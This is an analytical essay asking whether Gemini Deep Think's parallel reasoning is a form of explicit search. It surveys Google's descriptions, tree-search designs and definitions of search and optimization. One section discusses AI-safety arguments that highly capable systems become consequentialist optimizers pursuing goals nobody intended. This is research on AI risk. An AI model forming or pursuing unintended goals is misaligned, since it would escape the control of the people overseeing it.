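# Does parallel sampling with self-selection count as explicit search?

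## The question and the ideas it rests on

Gemini Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini language model that follows several lines of reasoning at once before giving one answer. In July 2025 an advanced version scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. A chess program searches by laying out possible moves, scoring the positions they lead to and following up the ones that score well. Deep Think seemed to write out proofs in ordinary mathematical prose without doing any of this. But it also made several attempts at once and settled on one answer, and it is not obvious whether that counts as searching too.

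### Two olympiads

A year earlier, Google DeepMind had tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how people first translated the problems by hand into formal languages, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof then searched over possible proof steps in one such language, Lean, while AlphaGeometry 2 combined several search trees to work on the geometry. They solved four of the six problems, one within minutes and the others in up to three days. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems scored 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold of 29.

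Deep Think did not use most of this apparatus. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the model worked entirely in natural language, from the official problem statements to the finished proofs, within the 4.5-hour limit. The news site The Decoder adds that the limit applied to each session and that the system used no external tools. Five of its solutions earned full marks. Luong and Lockhart describe the method only briefly, as "parallel thinking", in which the model explores and combines several possible solutions instead of following a single line. The IMO's coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they apply to students but did not review the system or process that produced them, so outsiders have to rely on Google's account of the method.

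The score is no longer novel. OpenAI also reached 35 points in 2025, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the owner of the RedNote app), announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42, which only seven of that year's 666 human contestants did, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), citing Agence France-Presse. The 2025 result still matters here because the same laboratory had used visible search in 2024 and did better a year later without it.

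### One problem, three solutions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and it is the usual reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on two occasions, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Suppose a model has just written "4" in the middle of a calculation, and the next token is "×" with probability 0.95 and "+" with probability 0.05. The model will write "+" in about one run in twenty, and the rest of that run will continue from the wrong operation because every later token depends on all the text before it.

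A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical when one wants variety. Even at 0, two runs can differ, which Thinking Machines traced to the way servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one is chosen.

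A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate it with a sum about a car park. Three cars are there, two more arrive, and the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" before it gives the answer. Besides showing the reader how the model got there, the working becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next token.

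Now take a made-up problem that is only a little harder. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many remain? Three runs on that prompt might come out like this:

- **Solution A.** 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 15 = 9. The answer is 9.
- **Solution B.** 4 + 6 = 10. 15 − 10 = 5. The answer is 5.
- **Solution C.** Fifteen rolls are two full trays and 3 more. Two trays remain, which hold 12 rolls, and 12 − 3 = 9. The answer is 9.

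Each solution is a candidate, which a procedure may keep, drop or extend. In parallel sampling, the model writes each of the three solutions without access to the other two. The solutions differ by chance. A's use of the direct route did not cause C to take a roundabout one, and the procedure did not choose B's approach to test whether adding would work.

Something then has to turn three candidates into one answer. The simplest device is a vote, which here returns 9. Wang and colleagues proposed this under the name self-consistency, and their reason for expecting it to work is that correct lines of reasoning tend to meet at the same answer while mistaken ones scatter. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school problems. The right answer does not even need a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide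 to Agentic AI* gives the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time: voting still recovers the correct answer if the wrong ones are spread thinly enough. (If most of the runs make the same mistake, of course, the vote returns the mistake.)

Voting doesn't work for olympiad proofs, though. Wang and colleagues note that their method needs answers from a fixed set, so that a program can count matching answers. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no sentences, so a system that drafts several proofs needs another way to choose among them or merge them.

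### Scoring, combining and steering

One such way is to score the candidates. A verifier is whatever does the scoring. It can be a proof checker such as Lean, a second model trained to grade solutions, or the same language model that wrote the candidates. Best-of-N draws N complete candidates and returns the one with the highest score. In self-selection, the choice depends on the judgement of the model that wrote the candidates. For the baker's rolls, this could mean putting A, B and C into a new prompt and asking the model which is right. The result then depends on how well the model judges its own work. *V1* (2026), a paper on training one model both to solve problems and to compare solutions in pairs, argues that a large number of samples is useful only if the model can reliably identify the correct one.

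Aggregation, in the strict sense, means writing a new answer from several candidates. A model might take C's method, add A's calculation as a check and leave out B. The new answer can sometimes be better than every candidate, which is impossible when the model only selects one of them. *KARL* (2026), which describes an AI agent for knowledge tasks, reports that on one benchmark, with five parallel attempts, the aggregated answer was better than all five in 23.7% of cases. According to *ParallelMuse* (2025), a paper on information-seeking agents, selection is efficient but often biased, while aggregation is more stable but requires working out which pieces of reasoning matter to the result. Many papers, including *V1*, use "aggregation" loosely for both operations, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone which one a system performs.

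This process takes several runs of the model, coordinated by a harness, which is the program that calls the model, stores its outputs and controls what happens next. For the baker's problem, the harness could be a short script that sends the prompt three times, saves the three texts and then sends a fourth prompt for the model to choose one. In other designs, the model takes over part of this work, such as deciding when to branch. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trains a model to write a marker when it reaches a difficult point. Several separate threads of reasoning then start from there, and the model summarises them before it resumes its main line of reasoning.

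So far, the model has finished every candidate before anything judged it. It finished Solution B even though the first line was wrong. Tree search instead stores partial candidates as branches, scores them before they are finished, and uses the scores to decide which to extend. Scoring an unfinished candidate is called partial evaluation. A tree search on the baker's problem could give "4 + 6 = 10" a low score, drop it, and generate another continuation of "4 × 6 = 24" instead. *Parallel-Probe* (2026), a paper on making parallel reasoning more efficient, describes step-wise verifiers used this way to cut off unproductive branches during the search.

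Other designs fall somewhere in between. In *Share More, Search Less* (2026), each branch writes some text, pauses, adds its findings to a shared pool, and continues with the pool in view. One branch's findings can therefore change what another writes next, which cannot happen in plain parallel sampling. The paper calls the method Collaborative Parallel Thinking but titles its description of the procedure "Collaborative Parallel Search".

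Research papers differ on which of these procedures count as search, so their usage can't settle whether Deep Think counts. *ParaThinker* (2025) classes majority voting, best-of-N and tree search together as search-based methods. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates independent sampling followed by a vote or a verifier from "search strategies" that guide the writing as it proceeds. A system that drew several proofs and had a verifier choose one would be searching by the first paper's usage but not by the second's.

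### The claim at stake

The label "explicit search" matters because a larger claim seems to depend on it. The claim is that any system able to solve very hard and unfamiliar problems must choose its actions by the outcomes it predicts for them. Writers on the risks of advanced AI call a system that chooses this way consequentialist. They take the word from ethics, where it refers to judging acts by their results, but their use has no moral content, since the outcomes the system aims at can be good or bad.

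*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI will be "approximately consequentialist" if it can greatly speed up new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which involves many different obstacles nobody has met before. It also argues that such systems will likely pursue goals nobody wanted them to have.

Search is relevant here because it is the most literal way of choosing by outcomes. A search generates options, works out where each leads, scores the results and takes the best. Some of these writers also think the danger lies in search. In a conversation recounted in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker says that the problem lies in the search for powerful plans, and that people wrongly place it in the AI that decides and acts. The speaker's reason is that it is hard to specify such a search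 so that the plans it finds do not kill everyone. On that view, a machine that only printed out plans would have the same problem.

The 2025 olympiad has looked like a counterexample to the claim that very capable thinking requires search, meaning a procedure that compares options by their results. The machine that did well at very hard mathematics in 2024 was openly searching, but in 2025 a language model writing prose got a better score. If the model did this without search, the reasoning goes, the claim is false or at least much weaker than its defenders suppose.

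The inference assumes, among other things, that Deep Think did not use search. Luong and Lockhart never say this. "Without search" is an interpretation of their announcement, and their statement that the model explores and combines multiple solutions could suggest that it did search. The inference also assumes that search and consequentialist planning always occur together. But a program can search for a proof without predicting anything about the world outside mathematics, and a network could conceivably evaluate future steps in its internal computation without producing a list of candidates that anyone could inspect.

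### The order of the judgement

Judging the case has to start with what Google has disclosed, because the announcement's brief description fits several quite different procedures. A plain vote is unlikely for proofs, but best-of-N, aggregation and some forms of tree search would all match. The next step is to define search, before comparing any procedures, because someone who compares first can pick whichever definition gives the answer they want. With a definition fixed, one can compare the procedures, from voting to tree search, and see which of them meet it.

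A procedure might meet the definition even if selection adds little, because a single run of the model would nearly always have been right anyway. We therefore need to measure how much selection improves the results. We also need to know which part of the system does the selecting. A harness that stores and ranks proofs may be searching even if the model inside it only writes text. In that case, "Deep Think searches" is true of the whole system but unproven for the model. We need to settle these points before we can say what the olympiad result implies about the claim that very capable thinking must plan by predicted outcomes.

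## What Google has disclosed about how Deep Think works

Google unveiled Deep Think at its developer conference in May 2025 and has described it repeatedly since, usually in a sentence or two. In each description, Gemini considers several possibilities at once. The descriptions don't establish how many lines of reasoning it follows, whether one line can use information from another, or what determines the final answer. But the wording has changed between statements, and some of the changes make certain procedures less likely.

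### From hypotheses to rounds

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has one short paragraph on Deep Think. According to Google, the mode blends in parallel thinking "during response generation", and Gemini produces several hypotheses and critiques them before arriving at an answer. The critic appears to be Gemini itself, or some version of it, since Google mentions no proof checker.

The paragraph does not define "hypothesis", which could mean a complete solution or only an idea about how to begin. Best-of-N criticises complete solutions, whereas criticising an opening idea before developing it is closer to partial evaluation. The phrase "during response generation" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the model branches while it writes, as Parallel-R1 does, or only that everything happens between the question and the answer.

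In the same report, Google distinguishes two ways of testing a model. A "single attempt" allows no majority vote or parallel computation, while "multiple attempts" lets the test procedure choose among candidate answers. Ordinary Gemini 2.5 models already reason for up to tens of thousands of tokens within a single attempt, so Deep Think adds something to a model that could already write a very long chain of thought.

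In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart's olympiad announcement introduced the word "combine", which doesn't describe either a vote or best-of-N well. The announcement also says that Google prepared the model specifically for the contest. Google gave it general hints on olympiad problems in its instructions, along with a curated corpus of good solutions, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some of the olympiad result may therefore come from training and prompting rather than from parallel thinking.

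Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* accompanied the public release in August. It says Gemini generates many ideas at once and considers them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time". The mention of revision is new, and "over time" implies that the model keeps working on ideas after generating them, which a system that draws its samples once and picks one does not do. The word "even" weakens this evidence slightly, since it may mean that the model can revise or combine ideas, not that it does so on every problem.

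Google adds that new reinforcement learning techniques encourage the model to use these "extended reasoning paths". Deep Think is therefore unlikely to be just the standard Gemini model with a script calling it several times. But Google doesn't explain what the training rewarded. The training could have taught the model to write longer chains, to make them differ from one another, to judge them or to merge them.

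The August release also differs from the system that won the olympiad medal. Google calls it a faster variation of a model that takes hours on hard problems. It can run code and use Google Search, while the olympiad system reportedly used no external tools. Statements about the August release may therefore not apply to the olympiad system.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, describes a model that uses parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test several hypotheses at once. The card gives input and output limits, but not the number of samples or any rule for choosing among them. For the app version's olympiad score, Google counted one answer per problem ("pass@1"), while the rival scores it took from the testing site MathArena were each the best of 32. So nobody picked the best of several Deep Think answers afterwards, and any selection among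 candidates must happen inside Deep Think before it returns an answer.

The most specific description comes from Google DeepMind (2025), which reported in September 2025 that a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then "iterate the solutions based on all attempts". An agent can therefore use other agents' work, at least after the first round. However, this system writes programs, which can be tested by running them, unlike proofs written in prose. The olympiad system may have worked in similar rounds with written criticism in place of tests, but Google DeepMind does not claim that it did.

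Google gave less detail about the Gemini 3 version. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, writes that the mode explores multiple hypotheses simultaneously and builds on the variants that competed in the two contests. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* (2025) also quotes Google's phrase "iterative rounds of reasoning", which again suggests more than one pass. Google's announcement of the February 2026 upgrade, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called it a "specialized reasoning mode" and described its results but not its mechanism.

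### "Multiple proof branches"

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, uses language closer to that of search. It collects case studies in which researchers used Gemini on open problems, mainly in theoretical computer science. Unless otherwise noted, the model is an advanced version of Deep Think internal to Google, similar to the one entered in the olympiad.

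Woodruff and colleagues define parallel thinking as "exploring multiple proof branches simultaneously". They repeat the olympiad announcement's phrase about exploring and combining solutions, and say the approach "aligns with" earlier research on tree-based search in mathematical reasoning. For that research they cite *Tree of Thoughts: Deliberate Problem Solving with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes a tree search in which a language model both proposes and rates the partial solutions.

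The statement that Deep Think "aligns with" Tree of Thoughts is the strongest support in Google's statements for calling Deep Think a tree search. It should count for something, since the paper's authors include people who worked on advanced versions of the model and evidently thought the comparison apt. But "aligns with" only means that the two are similar. Both consider several lines of reasoning where an ordinary model follows one, and a system could do that without ever storing or scoring a partial solution. If Deep Think ran the 2023 Tree of Thoughts method or a descendant of it, the paper would probably say that it uses or builds on that method.

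The word "branches" is also inconclusive. In a tree search, two branches share some work and then split at a point the program has recorded, but in ordinary speech a branch can be any alternative. A mathematician might use the word for three proofs that were started separately and share only the problem statement.

In the same passage, Woodruff and colleagues report that they added "a long linear chain of interactive verification calls at the output", and human experts also checked the results. A call is a request that a program or a person sends to the model. At least some of the checking in these case studies therefore happened after Deep Think had produced an answer, and these calls ran one after another.

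*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) includes a diagram of the pipeline. It shows a wide exploration of possible solutions narrowing through a filter into "deep reasoning", followed by a long stage of automated and human verification. The filter suggests that the pipeline discards some of what it explores. The caption places the exploration "at the network layer", which could mean inside the neural network, but Luong and Mirrokni don't explain the term. The filter icon and caption are not enough evidence to infer a mechanism.

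### Two procedures built around Deep Think

Google has been much more open about two systems that use Deep Think as a component. One is Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics that Luong and Mirrokni describe in the same post. It works in a loop:

1. A generator writes a candidate solution to the problem.
2. A verifier reads the candidate and looks for flaws, working in ordinary language rather than in a formal one such as Lean.
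3. If the verifier finds the candidate correct, the agent returns it.
4. If the candidate needs only minor fixes, a reviser changes it and the verifier reads it again.
5. If the candidate has a critical flaw, the generator starts over.

If the generator wrote a proof that divides by a quantity that could be zero, the verifier might send it to the reviser, which would add the missing case. If the proof instead assumed what it was meant to establish, there would be little to repair, and the generator would have to start again. Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem, which Luong and Mirrokni say made the researchers using it more efficient.

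The verifier's judgement decides what the agent does next, but the diagram of the loop shows only one candidate at a time, with no stored alternatives the agent could return to. Luong and Mirrokni call the agent "powered by" Deep Think without specifying whether the same model fills all three roles, or whether the generator can see its rejected attempt when it starts over. In either case, the loop is part of Aletheia rather than Deep Think. Deep Think might work in a similar way internally, but the fact that an agent calls it repeatedly is not evidence that it does.

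The other system is an undisguised tree search, and Google's researchers call it one. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, give a fuller account of a case that they had also written up for Section 6.1 of the paper by Woodruff and colleagues. The problem concerns cosmic strings, hypothetical thread-like defects that may have formed in the early universe. To predict the gravitational waves that a loop of such string would give off, physicists have to evaluate an integral over a sphere. The integrand is a product of two copies of this function, taken along two different directions:

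f(t) = [1 − (−1)^N cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²), for t between −1 and 1

N is a whole number that labels the frequency of the waves. The denominator goes to zero at both ends of the range, which makes standard numerical integration unstable and the usual algebraic expansions difficult. Earlier attempts, some using AI, had produced only partial or approximate solutions.

The search was for a way to derive the answer. One strategy is to write f(t) as a sum of powers of t. This is mathematically correct, but the coefficients involve huge numbers that almost cancel, so rounding errors overwhelm the result for large N. Another strategy uses Gegenbauer polynomials, a family of polynomials for which the formula for each coefficient contains the factor 1 − t², which exactly cancels the troublesome denominator.

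Each node of the tree held an intermediate mathematical expression and a short Python program that computed its value. The search program ran this code at random settings of the problem and compared the output with a high-precision numerical calculation of the integral. It gave a good score when the two agreed. If the code crashed or the numbers diverged, it sent the error message and the size of the error back to Deep Think, which could use them to correct the derivation.

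The program chose which node to extend using a rule called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bound). PUCT favours branches that have scored well but gives a bonus to rarely visited ones, so that the program doesn't spend all its effort on an early success. The search covered about 600 nodes, and the numerical check eliminated more than 80% of them.

Deep Think proposed the expressions, did the algebra and wrote the Python. Brenner and colleagues also asked it to judge how elegant or viable a step was and to anticipate problems later in the derivation, but the score they describe depends on numerical agreement. The surrounding program kept the tree, ran the checks, assigned the scores and chose where to continue.

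People also did part of the work. After the search found a valid method, the researchers told the model not to use it again, and so obtained six different methods. The Gegenbauer method at first gave an exact answer as an infinite sum. A researcher then manually opened a new session with a larger version of Deep Think and asked it to check and simplify the results. The larger model corrected a mistake in one of the other methods, identified how that method related to the Gegenbauer one, and reduced the infinite sum to a finite formula. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "autonomously solving", but the text describes this last step as a handoff between a person and the AI rather than a fully autonomous process.

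The tree in this case was outside Deep Think. It recorded the expressions that the model returned, and would have looked the same whether the model had reached each one through a single chain of thought, a dozen parallel ones or a smaller tree of its own. The researchers would have had reason to build the outer tree even if Deep Think already contained one, because the outer tree supplied a numerical check that the model's own judgement could not replace, and a search over broad strategies can contain another search over individual steps. The experiment shows that Deep Think can serve as the proposer in a tree search, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the olympiad system was itself a tree search.

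### Four designs that fit

"Parallel sampling with self-selection" is an outsider's description of Deep Think. On the day of the August release, SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out powerful creative problem-solving AI model Deep Think* (2025) paraphrased Google as saying that the model considers multiple ideas and chooses the best answer. OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* uses much the same wording and also calls Deep Think a "multi-agent model". Google wrote that Gemini arrives at "the best answer", but in the same sentence it mentioned revising and combining ideas, which the paraphrases leave out.

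Whether Deep Think uses parallel sampling is also uncertain, because Google has said only that the lines of reasoning run at the same time, not that they are independent. At least four designs are consistent with its statements.

| Design | What happens | Wording that suggests it | What a record of one run would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, then a choice | The model writes several complete solutions separately and returns one of them | Gemini critiques several hypotheses before it answers (Google, technical report) | The final answer matches one of the candidates |
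| Independent samples, then a merged answer | The model reads all the solutions and writes a new one | "Explore and combine" (Luong and Lockhart) | The final answer is new text that draws on several candidates |
| Repeated rounds | Solutions from one round go into the prompts for the next | Agents iterate "based on all attempts" (Google DeepMind, programming contest) | Later prompts contain earlier solutions |
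| Branching partway | Lines of reasoning share a beginning and divide later | "Multiple proof branches" (Woodruff and colleagues) | Several lines continue from the same unfinished text |

A real system could mix these approaches, for example by running two rounds and then merging the remaining candidates. A single choice among independent samples fits Google's wording worst, since Google repeatedly uses "combine", "revise" and "iterate". Repeated rounds have the most support, although the strongest evidence concerns programming rather than proofs. The evidence for branching partway is mainly one word in one paper, but nothing Google has published rules it out.

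A log of one complete run would show which of the four designs Deep Think uses, if it listed the text in the model's context each time the model started or resumed writing, and what happened to the text it produced. The number of samples wouldn't be enough, because any of the four designs could use 32 lines of reasoning. Luong and Mirrokni's graphs of Deep Think's results against the amount of computation it uses aren't enough either, because extra computation could go toward more samples, more rounds or longer chains.

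For branching, the log would also need to include any scores the system gave to unfinished work. If a low score stopped a branch or moved effort to another one, Deep Think was running a tree search. If every branch finished before anything judged it, the system was sampling in parallel from a shared beginning.

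## Which definition of search to use

Two people could read a complete log of a Deep Think run and still disagree about whether the system had searched, because they might define search differently. Computer scientists and writers on AI safety have defined it, or something close to it, for different purposes. The simplest disputed procedure, independent sampling followed by a choice, meets some of these definitions but not others. Google's wording suggests that Deep Think does something more elaborate, but the simple case is the best one for trying out a definition.

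### Generating and testing

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, used their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) to explain how a machine that manipulates symbols can act intelligently. Generalising from twenty years of building programs, they proposed that such a machine solves problems by search, that is, by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a ...". A symbol structure is any arrangement of symbols that a program can hold and change, such as an equation, a chess position or a draft proof.

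Newell and Simon describe a problem as having a generator of potential solutions and a test for actual ones. Solving the problem means generating something that passes the test. Their example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could produce numbers one after another and substitute each for X. Newell and Simon would not call that generator intelligent, but the program would still be generating and testing. A better generator subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C to get X = (D − B)/(A − C) without a wrong step.

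They count this tidy derivation as search too, though they concede it is an unusual example. They give the size of a search tree as B^D, where B is the number of new branches at each expression and D is the depth. For the algebra problem B is 1, so the tree is a single line. Search in their sense therefore doesn't require alternatives, and a single chain of thought that proceeds step by step to an answer could qualify.

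Newell and Simon also deny that the amount of search measures the amount of intelligence. A system that knows enough goes more or less straight to the solution. On this view, the 2025 olympiad model probably still needed search, but less than the 2024 systems did, because it had a better generator.

Independent drafts can count as search under Newell and Simon's definition, even though it mentions "progressively modifying" structures and no draft is a modification of another. Elsewhere in the lecture, they describe search as the "successive generation of potential solution structures", and they speak of "random search" where nothing about the problem could guide the generator. They also allow for an unreliable test, since they describe chess programs as judging moves by "approximate, and often erroneous, measures". Best-of-N still differs from generate-and-test in when it stops. Generate-and-test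 continues until a candidate passes, whereas best-of-N stops after N candidates and returns the highest scorer even if all of them are wrong.

### States and a frontier

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had a more practical aim in *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook. They teach the reader to program an agent that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The programmer specifies an initial state, the actions available in each state, the state each action leads to, a test for the goal and the cost of a path.

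Their example is a driver in Arad, Romania, who has to get to Bucharest. Roads lead from Arad to Sibiu, Timisoara and Zerind. These three towns are Arad's successors, the states that can be reached from it in one action. Suppose the program tries Sibiu first. Sibiu is not the goal, so the program generates Sibiu's four successors, which include Arad. Those four, together with Timisoara and Zerind, now make up the frontier, the set of states that the program has generated but not yet explored further. The program may continue from any of them.

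Russell and Norvig describe the essence of search as following one option and putting the others aside "in case the first choice does not lead to a solution". All their search algorithms share the same loop and differ mainly in which option they take next from the frontier, the set of options still to be explored. Choosing the next option doesn't require a score. Breadth-first search, for example, explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on, without estimating which paths are promising. Algorithms that do make such estimates belong to a separate class, called informed or heuristic search.

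Written reasoning fits this scheme. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far. An action adds a sentence or a line, and the longer text is the next state. So a program can run a state-space search over chains of thought if it keeps a frontier of unfinished ones.

### Optimizers, selection and control

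Writers on AI safety worried instead that a model trained to score well on one objective might itself pursue an objective, possibly a different one. To say which models this applied to, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Abram Demski quotes this definition in *Selection vs Control*.

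Under this definition, a system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. The word "internally" also makes the answer depend on whether the system includes the harness or only the neural network.

Demski thinks that "optimization" covers two kinds of process that people confuse. A selection process can try any of the options, gets feedback on each one it tries, and outputs one at the end. A control process has only one path. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to correct its course, but it cannot fly several routes and keep the best. A system can also combine the two. A chess program is a controller because it cannot take back moves during a game, but it picks each move by selection among the many it considers.

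Parallel sampling also combines selection and control. While the model writes a solution, it resembles the missile because it cannot take back any token. It can write "that was wrong" and try something else, but the mistake stays in the text. Choosing among the finished solutions is selection. Demski offers no formal criterion for the distinction, but his most basic example of selection, a filter that accepts some things and rejects others, fits this case well. He considers a filter's power limited because it works only once, whereas natural selection achieves far more by repeating the process.

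### Five tests

Between them, the four definitions suggest five yes-or-no questions to ask about any procedure:

1. Alternatives: are there several distinct candidates?
2. Scoring: does something score each candidate?
3. Decision: does the score decide the outcome?
4. Steering: do the scores of unfinished candidates influence what the system generates next?
5. Return: can the procedure go back to a branch it had abandoned and continue from there?

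The scoring and decision tests come from generate-and-test. The alternatives test comes from selection and is stricter than Newell and Simon's definition, since their algebra derivation would fail it. The return test corresponds to the frontier, the set of states waiting to be explored. The steering test separates informed search from breadth-first search, which can go back to any waiting state without scoring any of them.

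Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, set out independent sampling precisely enough to test. The user fixes N in advance, the model draws solutions y¹ to yᴺ, and a function F turns them into the final answer ŷ:

ŷ = F(y¹, y², …, yᴺ)

For the baker's rolls, N is 3 and F might be a prompt in which the model grades Solutions A, B and C.

The procedure has alternatives as long as the samples differ, which they wouldn't if the model wrote Solution A three times. It passes the scoring test if the model grades each solution. The pass is weaker if the model only picks the best solution, because it then compares the candidates without recording a separate score for each. The procedure also passes the decision test, because the harness would return a different solution if the grades came out differently.

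Steering fails because F takes only finished solutions as inputs, and nothing it computes goes back to the model that wrote them. Return also fails because the procedure has no unfinished branch to resume. When B gets a low grade, the harness doesn't go back to the "4" at the start of B and try "×" instead. It still has A and C, but it would have had them whatever grade B got.

| Definition | What it requires | Tests that matter | Verdict on independent sampling followed by a choice |
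|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-test (Newell and Simon) | A generator of potential solutions and a test for them | Scoring, decision | Passes, although it may return a candidate that no sound test would accept |
| State-space search (Russell and Norvig) | A frontier of unexplored states from which the program can continue | Alternatives, return | Fails |
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Internal search for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective | Alternatives, scoring, decision | Passes for the whole system if its scorer counts as an explicit objective; undetermined for the model alone |
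| Selection (Demski) | Feedback on several explicit options and one final output | Alternatives, scoring, decision | Passes in the weakest form, as a filter |

The optimizer verdict is the least certain. If a separate scoring model ranks the proofs, the objective is easy to locate. In self-selection, the only explicit statement of the objective may be a line in a prompt asking for the most rigorous proof, and the network that wrote the proofs also applies this standard. The definition doesn't settle whether the prompt represents the objective explicitly or only refers to a standard spread through the network, and either reading is reasonable.

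Steering should have its own test because it can greatly reduce the number of tries needed to find a solution. Suppose a proof needs four steps and a model gets each one right once in 32 tries. A complete draft is right about once in a million tries (32⁴ = 1,048,576). If a scorer can recognise a correct step as soon as the model writes it, the program needs an average of 32 tries per step, or 128 in all. This assumes a perfect scorer, and judging an unfinished olympiad proof is hard. An imperfect scorer will sometimes reject the right branch, and then it matters whether the program can return to it.

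Ugadiarov and colleagues trained one scoring network and used it both to rank 32 finished solutions and to guide a tree search over unfinished ones. On Game24, a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, ranking finished solutions gave 54.1% accuracy. Two versions of tree search averaged 72% and 74% with fewer tokens, though their results varied widely with the settings. On grade-school maths problems, the gap was only two or three percentage points. The language model was Llama 2 7B, which is small and old, so these results are weak evidence about Deep Think, but they suggest that steering unfinished solutions can matter a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

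### A tree that branches once

One could still argue that parallel sampling is a tree search with a simple tree. The prompt is the root, each of the N solutions is a branch, and the procedure scores the end of each branch and picks the best.

Calling parallel sampling a tree is formally correct but adds no information about how the procedure works, because any choice from a list can be drawn as a tree, including the choice of a main course from a menu. A tree-search program has to keep deciding which unfinished branch to extend. In parallel sampling, the root is the only branching point and each branch runs to its end regardless of the others, so there is nothing to decide until all of them have finished. In Newell and Simon's notation, if one treats a whole solution as a single step, parallel sampling has B = N and D = 1. A single chain of thought is the opposite extreme, with B = 1 and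 a large D.

The picture becomes informative when the problem itself has a tree. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) studied CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With four numbers there are 1,152 possible paths, so every complete attempt, right or wrong, ends at a known place on the tree. They trained one small model on records of depth-first search, which follows a path to its end and then backs up to try another, and these records included all the wrong turns. They trained a second model on correct solutions only and let it make independent attempts.

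Qin and colleagues could then compare the two models directly by counting the dead ends the first reached before it found the solution and the attempts the second needed. On the problems it solved, the second model usually succeeded within ten attempts, with far fewer mistakes than depth-first search or the model trained to imitate it. Sampling worked well here because the model had learned to make good guesses, much as Newell and Simon would have expected. But the tree was a property of the game, and the sampling procedure kept no record of the branches it had tried, so it could reach the same dead end twice.

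An olympiad problem doesn't come with a list of 1,152 paths. If someone draws Deep Think's proofs as a tree, we should ask whether the system used those branching points or the person added them afterwards.

### How researchers use the word

Parallel sampling only slightly resembles breadth-first search, although Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* that parallel reasoning "mimics a breadth-first search by exploring multiple paths at once". Breadth-first search generates every option at one level before it moves to the next, so with ten options per step it has generated more than 1.1 million nodes by the sixth step. Thirty-two independent samples have produced at most 192 by then, all chosen at random, and some may be identical. Wang, Niu and colleagues put voting, ranking methods such as best-of-N, and structured methods such as Tree of Thoughts into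 separate categories, and they describe Tree of Thoughts as a tree search.

Planning researchers also use "search" broadly. In a paper presented at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning and scheduling, Ugadiarov and colleagues use the phrase "search over multiple reasoning trajectories" for methods ranging from sampling several chains of thought to tree search. They contrast these methods with a single chain of thought, which in its standard form has no mechanism for exploring alternatives.

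Qin and colleagues count independent samples as search. They call best-of-N "parallel search" and reserve "sequential search" for backtracking within one chain of thought, where the model writes out an attempt and, if it fails, tries another in the same text. They say that tree-based methods "bridge the two". They found that, with equal computation, parallel sampling did better on CountDown and backtracking did better on Sudoku.

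*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "search" even more broadly, applying it to a model whose preferred answer changes during its hidden computation, even though no program has stored any candidates.

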